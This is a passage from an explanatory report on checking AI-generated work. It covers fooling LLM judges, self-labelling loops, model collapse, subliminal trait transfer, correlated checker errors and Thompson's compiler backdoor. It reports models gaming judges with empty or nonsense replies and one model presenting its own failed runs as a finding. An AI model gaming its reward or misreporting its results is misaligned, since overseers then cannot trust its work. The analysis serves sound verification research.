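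Some answers, such as long formulas or explanations, are hard to compare with an answer key using fixed rules, so developers have a language model do it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model judge made the most difference when the training answers were hard to check.

Many AI judges are easily fooled by replies that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that they noticed the problem when a model in training began replying only with phrases such as "Thought process:" and its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding it. On a set of general questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted this reply 67% of the time, GPT-4o 29% and Claude 4 0.5%. Llama 3 70B accepted a single blank space 77% of the time. The researchers trained new judges with 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers, and these judges accepted almost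 none of the empty replies.

Some newer judges are also much harder to fool. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested seven judges on 14 tricks, and a 2026 Qwen model accepted essentially only one.

A judge's ordinary accuracy poorly predicts whether a model will exploit the judge. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges on hard problems, and models exploited the more accurate one in all three training runs but the other in only one. Huang and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they fine-tuned a judge. Its accuracy improved, but after about 450 training steps the model it was grading learned to earn rewards with a single "{" or with gibberish.

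The danger of a trick depends on how often the model writes it and how often the judge accepts it. A trick that appears in 1 of 1,000 replies and is always accepted is rewarded once. A trick that appears in 20 of 1,000 replies and is accepted half the time is rewarded 10 times, so training is likely to reinforce it first. Multiplying the two rates predicted the first trick to spread in all 12 of the main runs with exploitation, while the judge's acceptance rate alone predicted it in only six.

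However, Lyu and colleagues had planted the tricks by fine-tuning the models on them. The original model used them in only 19 of 174,760 replies, and the runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiment is therefore good evidence of which weakness a model will find first, but not of how often models find one unaided.

### Random mistakes and exploitable ones

Reinforcement learning can tolerate many random mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) explains this with a simple quantity:

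J = share of right solutions accepted − share of wrong solutions accepted

For the verifier in the table of 10,000 attempts, J is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. As long as J is positive, correct solutions receive higher rewards than wrong ones on average, and the verifier's mistakes mainly slow learning. At zero the verdicts carry no information, and below zero training favours wrong solutions.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested the effect of verifier errors by randomly changing verdicts on programming tasks. With error rates of 5% in both directions, the best average test reward was 0.892. It was 0.869 at 30% and 0.781 at 50%, when verdicts were random. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so small differences mean little.

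A checker's average error rate doesn't show whether a model can learn to trigger its errors. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers made a checker wrongly accept answers containing the trigger "python", and the accuracy of the model being trained fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Weak unit tests also make repeated mistakes, but the wrong programs they accept may share no feature that a model can reuse, which would explain why the tests did so little damage.

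Developers can't tell from rising rewards which kind of mistake is present. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) showed that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, so developers need to check correctness separately, at least on a sample.

### Problems that models write for themselves

Problems with reliable answers are in short supply, so some researchers have models write the problems as well. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a model that proposes coding tasks and then solves them. Running the code in Python shows whether each task is valid and whether the model's answer is right, without relying on the model's own judgment.

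R-Zero has no outside check on its answers. It trains two copies of one model, a challenger that writes problems and a solver that attempts them. The challenger is rewarded most when the solver succeeds about half the time, and the system treats the solver's most common answer to each problem as correct. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks this way, but that label quality and performance both declined after a few rounds.

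The decline occurs because the challenger searches for problems that are hard for the solver, and a majority vote is most likely to be wrong on those problems. *AERO* (2026), which describes a similar system, reports that only 35.06% of majority-vote labels were right by the fifth round. Its own labelling method was more accurate but also got worse as the problems became harder.

A wrong label doesn't make every reward wrong. Suppose the right answer is 12 and eight attempts give 7, 7, 12, 9, 15, 30, 4 and 18. The label is 7 because it gets the most votes, so training wrongly rewards two attempts and wrongly rejects the 12, but correctly rejects the other five. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the labels were right at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were. This effect weakens as the model's answers converge. In another study, the share of correct rewards fell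 from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

Label accuracy doesn't always fall. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that it rose over three rounds. That system was given the answers to some problems, and it labelled an existing pool of problems instead of inventing harder ones. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a similar attempt to stabilize R-Zero by showing the challenger a few human-written examples.

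Models can also write the tests for a task, but these need checking too. When Rajan had a model write tests to block wrong fixes, 61.9% of the tests also rejected the project's own correct fix. Running every new test on a trusted fix, if one exists, catches this mistake.

### What a right answer leaves unchecked

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is right. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. An answer checker would accept the first solution, and a model trained on it would learn the false rule.

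Guessing can have the same effect. Suppose a model solves half of a set of five-option multiple-choice questions and guesses the rest. A fifth of its guesses, or 10% of all the questions, will be right. Answer matching would keep 60% of the solutions, and one in six of those would contain reasoning that didn't produce the answer.

*Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) points out that most methods for training a model on its own reasoning assume that a right answer implies right reasoning. The paper's method trains a separate classifier to tell good reasoning from bad, but that classifier is also a model and can make mistakes. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model learned from a judge that scored individual steps. When researchers reworded the model's answers, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, because the judge had partly been rewarding style.

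Another study in the survey used logic puzzles in which models had to find a general rule. The checker tested only whether each example ended up with the right label, and on up to 74% of the hard puzzles, one trained model listed the labels without finding a rule.

Answer checking also doesn't assess how the reasoning is written. R1-Zero was rewarded for correct answers even though its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages, so DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency when it trained R1. A checker can even cause a model to switch languages, as in an experiment where the model learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English.

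## Faults that generated data can pass on unseen

A verifier can correctly accept every solution in a dataset and still miss a fault in the dataset as a whole. For example, if all the solutions use the same method, the next model trains only on that method. When models train on one another's output for several generations, this loss of variety can build up into what researchers call model collapse. Generated data can also carry a trait of the model that wrote it, such as a liking for owls, even if the data has nothing to do with owls, an effect called subliminal learning.

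### How variety disappears

Suppose one document in a thousand in a training set is about beekeeping, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them is about beekeeping is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Chance can also make the subject more common from one model to the next. But if it disappears from the documents, a model trained only on them can't learn it, and neither can any later model if each trains only on the previous one's output.

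The same thing happens with plain numbers. Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Fit a new normal distribution to the 100 numbers, draw 100 more from it, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, which *ForTIFAI* (2025) uses in a similar demonstration, is

σ̂² = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

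When the variance of a sample of n = 100 points is calculated by dividing by n, it is on average (n − 1)/n, or 0.99, of the true variance, because the sample's own mean x̄ fits the sample better than the true mean does. If each round draws a new sample from a distribution with the variance estimated in the previous round, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original.

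The loss is greatest among extreme values. In the original distribution, about 1 number in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, only about 1 in 1.4 million lies that far from the mean. Someone who inspected the numbers one by one would find nothing wrong, because each would be ordinary in the original data.

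Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the estimate, so the expected variance stays at 1. The variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1, as *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves for samples of three or more. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. If the factor is 1.5 in one round and 0.5 in the next, a variance of 1 falls to 0.75. A few runs with very large variances keep the average at 1 while the variance shrinks in most runs. With 100 numbers per round, a typical run has about 36% of its original variance left after 100 rounds.

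### Replacing the original data or keeping it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it write a continuation for every 64-token passage. They trained the next model on those continuations and repeated the process for nine generations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text. When none of the original text was kept, later models were 20 to 28 points worse. When each round kept a random 10% of the original text, they got only slightly worse.

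These models deteriorated, but whether they collapsed depends on the definition. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to a total loss of variety. They point out that in a 2023 version of the OPT experiment, perplexity rose, fell again and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, so quality dropped but did not keep declining.

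In many early experiments, researchers also threw away the old data after every round. To test whether this mattered, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of stories, which either replaced the old ones or were added to them. The error on real stories rose from round to round when the old stories were replaced, but stayed level or fell when they were kept. The extra text alone doesn't explain this, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers trained them on equally large sets of only synthetic stories.

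For a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship, they could calculate the error after n rounds exactly. If E₁ is the error after the first round, then

- replacing the data gives E₁ · n
- keeping all of it gives E₁ · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times E₁ with replacement and 1.63 times E₁ with accumulation. In round n, the new data makes up 1/n of the training set, so its random errors add only 1/n² as much to the squared error.

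Keeping the original data limits the damage but does not always prevent it. In a test on pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly when generated pictures were added to the originals, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

### When keeping real data is not enough

Random errors partly cancel out as data accumulates, but systematic ones don't. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a mixture of real data and synthetic data whose answers follow a slightly wrong rule. For a straight-line model with plenty of data, the error is about

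E ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the noise in the answers, d is the number of weights to learn, n is the number of examples, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how wrong the synthetic rule is. Suppose σ² and c² are both 1, d is 100 and a tenth of the data is synthetic. With 10,000 examples, the error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With a million, it is 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101. A hundredfold increase in data only about halves the error, whereas with real data alone the error would fall to a hundredth of its earlier value. Giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't make them useful in a large dataset either, because their best weight approaches zero as the dataset grows.

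Dohmatob and colleagues warn that even 1% synthetic data can cause this strong form of collapse. In the example above, a 1% share would keep the error from falling below 0.0001, which matters only to a developer with enough real data to get that low. In their test on language models, synthetic stories slowed the gains from additional text. They expected the gains to stop eventually, but didn't run the experiment that far. Their result is compatible with that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, since an error can stop falling without growing forever.

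Selection by a verifier tackles the wrong rule directly. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analysed problems with two possible answers and unlimited generated data. The new model learns the right rule if the generator's error rate is below

p* = 1 ÷ (1 + ψ/φ)

where φ is the share of right answers the verifier accepts and ψ is the share of wrong ones. Without a verifier, p* is 0.5. The example verifier from the previous section, which accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, raises it to 0.95, the error rate at which half of the accepted answers were wrong. With limited data the change is more gradual.

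Their experiments also show that an unreliable generator can produce many good answers. They trained a small Transformer to calculate a matrix's eigenvalues. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth on 20.2% of problems, but on 60.4% of problems, at least one of 50 candidate answers was that close. The model's own probabilities did not help identify the accurate answers. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the generator. When a perfect verifier chose the training answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

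A more capable model isn't necessarily better at selecting training data. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 summarise news articles, then used Llama 3, which wrote better summaries, to choose which of Llama 2's to train on. This worked about as well as choosing at random, while Llama 2's own choices gave better results. Any selector can choose only from what the generator wrote, so it can't bring back a subject that has disappeared from the generator's output.

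### Model collapse in current practice

Developers rarely train models under the conditions that produced the worst experimental results. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for the third, and argue that it is unrealistic to assume developers discard all earlier data each time. About 70% of NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset is still text from the web. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book, describes keeping human data in the mixture as the standard remedy. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) argues that even a shrinking share of real data can be enough to avoid collapse in repeatedly fitted normal distributions.

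The type of synthetic text matters too. Kang and colleagues, in a large study of data mixtures, saw no sign of collapse after one round of training on rephrased text mixed with web text. Textbook-style text generated from scratch did produce patterns like those the theory predicts. One round is a limited test, however, because later models may train on text from models that were themselves trained on generated text.

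The more realistic danger is that rare material gradually disappears, which average scores can hide. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared Llama 3 8B with a version fine-tuned on accumulated synthetic data, using school mathematics problems. The training strengthened skills the model already had and weakened some it had barely learned. Developers can look for such losses by counting how many documents cover each subject or how many different ways the documents begin. Counting revealed the repetition in Qwen 3's mathematics problems, but it finds a loss only in a category that someone thought to count.

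### Lists of numbers that carry a preference

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues first described subliminal learning in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in 2026. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. A language model, the teacher, receives an instruction such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time."
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random numbers.
3. A filter deletes every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
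4. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining lists without ever seeing the instruction.

The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal. They compare its answers with those of a control student trained on lists from a model without that instruction.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, raised the share of a Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% this way. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the animal results and extended the test to politicians. The student of a pro-Trump teacher named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for a control student. Hughes, in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, reports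 that models in the original study also picked up violent tendencies from data that never mentioned violence.

The filter fails because the lists contain almost nothing it can detect. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would pick out the teacher's list 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

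A whole dataset can reveal more than a single list. Suppose a preference raises the frequency of one number from 1% to 1.1%. Nobody could detect that in a list of ten numbers, but in 10,000 such lists the number should appear about 1,100 times instead of 1,000, a difference more than three times the usual random variation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately reconstructs the teacher's instruction from a full dataset. The method worked even on datasets that had failed to change the student.

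### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical weights, and fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights slightly. The student then takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. Under suitable conditions, this step can't move the student's weights against the overall direction of the teacher's change, and it usually moves them partly in that direction.

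A model with two weights shows why. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and fine-tuning has changed the teacher's weights by (0.1, 0.2). For the input (3, −1), the teacher's output is now higher than the student's by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. To close the gap, training with learning rate η changes the student's weights by

η · 0.1 · (3, −1) = (0.3η, −0.1η)

The second weight moves the wrong way. To measure the overall agreement between the two changes, multiply them weight by weight and add the results:

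0.1 · 0.3η + 0.2 · (−0.1η) = 0.01η

This is η times the square of the gap, so it can't be negative for any input, even one unrelated to why the teacher was fine-tuned.

The argument requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters, so that the gap between them comes from the teacher's fine-tuning rather than from unrelated differences. The theorem covers a single small training step and doesn't predict how strong a preference will become.

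Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, which suggested that transfer required shared starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found weak transfer without them. They trained thousands of students on number lists and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. The first three rows of the table are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

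| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (Pythia 160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

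Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the number of successes in any row. But the strongest effects between different Pythia models often appeared only after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

### Disputed explanations

Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. A setting called the rank determines the size of the addition. In their tests, the transfer was strongest at an intermediate rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer in a much smaller model with all the weights trained, so LoRA may strengthen the effect but isn't essential to it.

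Researchers also disagree about what in the numbers carries the preference. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed patterns in their order. With the new lists, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier studies of larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that teacher and student share internal structures that link a preference to an otherwise meaningless pattern. This fits the strong effect between copies of one model, but the paper also claims that a shared starting point is required, which conflicts with Tang and colleagues' later results.

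Some models show little or no effect. Van der Weijden and colleagues saw almost none in Ministral 8B, and Nief and colleagues saw none in Llama 3.1. Even in Qwen, students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did. Training on the animal lists also cut Qwen's share of valid answers from about 99% to 50%, which a developer would probably notice.

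### Which pipelines are exposed

In practice, teacher and student often share a starting model. When developers have a model solve problems and then fine-tune the same base model on the accepted solutions, as in STaR, the two are as closely related as in the number experiment. A verifier that checks the final answers can't detect an unrelated trait in the solutions. However, the teacher must have an unwanted trait to pass on, and real solutions differ from lists of numbers. The effect was generally weaker when van der Weijden and colleagues used chess moves instead of numbers.

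The danger is probably smaller when the models are unrelated, as when DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models on its own model's reasoning. The same applies to most rewritten pretraining text, which developers also mix with a lot of human writing. Some danger may remain, since Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text.

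On-policy distillation, which developers increasingly use after pretraining, is more exposed to such faults. The student model writes the text, and training moves its probability for every possible next token towards the teacher's. Tang and colleagues transferred a preference for bears this way in 26 of 30 pairs in which the teacher and student were different models. With the 160-million-parameter models, transfer was not consistently stronger when the teacher and student were the same model. The researchers had removed mentions of bears from the text, but the teacher's probabilities still favoured animal words. Leaving those words out of the training signal greatly reduced the transfer, so a filter that examines only the text misses much of the problem.

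Testing the teacher first helps, but Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees. Developers can also test the student against a control, provided they know which trait to ask about and reproduce the conditions of the student's training. Nief and colleagues found that the Qwen student trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, and in 12.9% when tested without it.

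## When the checker is itself an AI system

AI systems now check much of what other AI systems make. Language models judge the answers in reasoning data, and Anthropic's automatic code reviewer runs on Claude, the model that also writes most of the company's code. Such checks are less useful when the checker misses the same faults as the system that produced the work.

### Two reviewers who each miss 10%

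Two checks are independent if learning that one has missed a fault doesn't change the chance that the other has missed it too. Say two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If they are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they always miss the same faults, both miss 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between:

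both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If both rates are 10% and the correlation is 0.5, the chance that both checkers miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faults, 55 get through, compared with 10 if the misses were uncorrelated.

To measure the correlation, someone has to give both reviewers the same known faults and compare which ones each misses, because it can't be calculated from their individual scores.

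### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers once hoped to get independence by having different people write the same program, then running all the versions and taking a majority vote. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions written this way fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs.

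Each version of the program was very reliable. Six never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, roughly ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and on two inputs eight versions failed at once. The programmers had not copied from one another, but some had made the same mistakes. Several, for example, had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the program used.

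The experiment used one problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. It shows that multiplying the versions' failure rates can make the combination look far safer than it is, not that a second version is useless.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Different language models make the same mistakes more often than random guessing would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

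Two systems can easily choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because people who write such questions include tempting wrong answers, and even unrelated systems could choose the same one. But whatever the cause, a checker that chooses the same wrong answer still accepts the mistake.

Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those with different makers and architectures. A better checker therefore makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may match those of the model it is checking. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared errors as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones because it marked right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong.

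Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

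The result can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6, however many such judges a developer adds. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%.

People disagree about some of these questions too, so a few of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. That can't fully explain them, because Kohli found about the same number of effective votes when the judges had to pick the better of two replies.

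One possible remedy is to use a checker from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models from five families, with simple classifiers that used a model's internal activity to judge whether each claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

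By the formula, if two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, cutting the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of faults both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving one reviewer's miss rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers that share to 2.9%. A developer choosing a checker should therefore consider its accuracy on the relevant kind of fault first, and its model family second.

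Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Two models judge a pair of opposite claims one at a time, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The method detects the shared errors in those 6 pairs. It misses the other 4, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because without the right answers this looks the same as both being correct. The method will find the fewest errors in models trained to be consistent, which developers would most like to use, because those models rarely contradict themselves.

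### A preference for one's own work

A checker can also be biased towards its own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability didn't reduce this bias and could make it worse.

A model's preference for its own output matters most when it chooses between components by reading them. If it compares its own plan for a dataset with a human baseline, it may pick its own even when the human plan is better. This preference doesn't affect direct measurements, such as the running time of a GPU kernel.

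A model can also misread its own results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who didn't already believe the setup was sound might have checked the token limit first.

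### Redwood, a chip design that an AI system also verified

In August 2026 the startup Architect Labs announced Redwood, an accelerator for running AI models in robots, drones and similar devices. Two human architects wrote a specification, and the company says its AI system used it to generate the circuit description, test environment, formal checks, drivers and kernels in under two weeks. *Redwood*, the company's paper, reports that no person intervened below the specification level.

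The company reports that every block reached more than 95% code and functional coverage. Code coverage is the share of the circuit description that the tests exercised. Functional coverage is the share of situations on a list that the tests reached, and in this case an AI system wrote the list. Neither figure measures whether the tests' expected results were right.

Suppose a specification says "round to the nearest whole number", and the architects want 2.5 to become 2, following the usual floating-point rule that ties go to the even number. An AI system reads the sentence as "round halves up" and designs a circuit that returns 3. If it uses the same reading in the test environment and the formal check, the test will expect 3 and the formal check will prove that the circuit always returns 3. Coverage could also reach 100% without revealing the error, because all three pieces of evidence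 would rest on the same misreading.

Redwood had some outside checks. Architect Labs used commercial design tools alongside its own formal engine, and the design runs Llama and Qwen models, which other companies developed. The correct output of those models doesn't depend on how the AI system understood the specification, so running them would expose most serious faults. Running them is less likely to reveal rare faults, because a language model can write sensible text despite an occasional small arithmetic error. The company also says the first version it moved from simulation to hardware contained "zero bugs", which can only mean that it found none.

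That hardware is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. If they find a fault, they can load a corrected design. Architect Labs says it can regenerate, recheck and redeploy most changes within 48 hours. Chip companies are careful before tape-out, when a design is sent for manufacture, because they can't correct a finished conventional chip this way. Redwood hasn't yet reached that stage. A Chinese translation of Architect Labs' paper cites an industry figure that only 14% of chip projects get working silicon at the first attempt.

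The performance claims are also partly estimates. The company projects that Redwood, made in Samsung's 8-nanometre process, would do 1.75 times as much work as NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano while using about 47% less power. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, points out that this compares projected figures for Redwood with measured figures for the Jetson. Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection", though a useful one.

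The company says a Qwen model running on Redwood has already helped design the next version. If an AI system both makes and checks its successor's parts, a fault in the system could persist in every later version.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how this could happen with ordinary software in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates human-readable source code into machine code, which people rarely read. Most compilers are written in the language they translate, so programmers use the old version of a compiler to build the new one.

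Thompson's attack takes three steps:

1. Change the compiler so that when it translates the login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account.
2. Change it again so that when it translates a compiler, it adds both changes.
3. Build this compiler once, then delete both changes from the source code.

The source code is now clean, but when anyone uses the existing compiler to build a new one, the old compiler puts both changes back. A programmer could read every line of source code for the compiler and the login program and find nothing, and rebuilding them would not help.

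### Wheeler's second compiler

David A. Wheeler published a practical test for this attack in 2005 and extended it in his 2009 dissertation. The test requires the suspect compiler, A, and a second, independently built compiler, T.

First, T translates A's source code. The resulting program, A₁, should behave as the source code specifies, though its machine code will differ from A's because another compiler produced it. A₁ then translates A's source code again, giving A₂. If A is clean and was built from that source, A and A₂ should match bit for bit, since compilers that behave identically produce identical output from the same input. If A contains Thompson's changes, A₂ will lack them and the two files will differ.

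T can be a poor compiler, or even contain hidden changes of its own, as long as it handles A's source code correctly and doesn't share any hidden changes in A. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code, so people still have to read the source code for faults.

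### What would correspond to this in AI development

Thompson's attack has to be planned, but an AI system could pass on a fault unintentionally because it has the same blind spot when it writes a component and when it reviews one. Generated data can also pass on a trait that nobody can see by reading the data, as the experiments with number lists showed. Wheeler's method helps with some components much more than with others.

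| Component | Independent rebuild | Should the results match? |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled software | Build the same source code with another compiler, then repeat as Wheeler did | Yes, exactly, if the build process is repeatable |
| GPU kernel | Have another developer's model write one from the same specification | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Trained weights | Run the same code and data on separately written training software | Only roughly, because small rounding differences grow during training |
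| Synthetic text | Have an unrelated model write text from the same prompts | No, because two faultless models would still write different text |

Rebuilding a kernel is more like the Knight and Leveson experiment than Wheeler's test. Agreement between two kernels is good evidence that they are correct only if their authors didn't misread the specification in the same way. Matching weights would help confirm that the stated code and data produced the model, but retraining on a harmful dataset would produce the same harmful model again.

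For synthetic text, a developer could train two student models on data from unrelated teachers and compare how they behave. If only one student showed a strong preference, the developer would have reason to investigate its teacher. No source code defines how a model should behave, though, so someone would have to judge each difference, and many would be harmless. Both students could also share a fault if their teachers had learned it from the same web pages.

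### A small checker that accepts work from any author

Some work is easy to check even when its author, whether a person or an AI system, is completely untrustworthy. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer by multiplying them.

A proof checker can verify a long argument by accepting each step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, such as concluding B from "A" and "if A, then B". Even if the AI systems that write and review a proof share every blind spot, the checker will reject the proof if a step is wrong. This is why the researchers who verified GPU kernels in Lean could let agents write the proofs. The amount of code that people have to trust can be small. The logical core of HOL Light, a well-known proof checker, is about 400 lines long.

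*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) applies this approach to hardware. One person directing a fleet of AI agents had a theorem from 1990 proved in such a core and sent a network circuit for manufacture. The whole system, from application to tape-out, took five weeks. Expert teams had needed years for earlier verified systems, such as the compiler CompCert and the operating-system core seL4. The paper grades the verification of each layer separately, which matters because a proof about one layer doesn't cover the others.

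As with the kernel proofs, people still need to check the formal statement. If the system that misread "round to the nearest whole number" also wrote that statement, it could produce a valid proof of the wrong rule.

The checker may also contain faults, as may the compiler and chip it depends on. Developers can reduce this risk by running the same proof through a second checker written by other people, ideally on different hardware. Lean users can already do this, because Lean can export proofs in a format that separately written checkers can read.

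## Why kernels and layouts can be checked and data and architectures must be tried

A proof checker can accept a kernel from an author nobody trusts, because there is a formula the kernel has to match. There is no such formula for a good dataset. Developers can decide whether to rely on a component before they use it if four conditions hold:

1. A specification exists that doesn't refer to how well the finished system performs.
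2. Finding out whether the component meets it costs much less than using the component and seeing what happens.
3. A component that is correct on its own stays correct inside the whole system.
4. Developers can measure in advance any quality that the specification leaves open, such as speed.

The second condition is related to Wei's point in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that some tasks, such as sudoku puzzles, are much easier to verify than to solve. But whether a component is worth checking depends on how the effort of checking compares with the harm of relying on a bad one. If a model writes a kernel in ten seconds and the check takes three minutes, the check is still worthwhile when a wrong kernel could spoil a month of training.

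| Component | Specification apart from final performance? | Cheap to decide? | Stays correct in the system? | Other quality measurable in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
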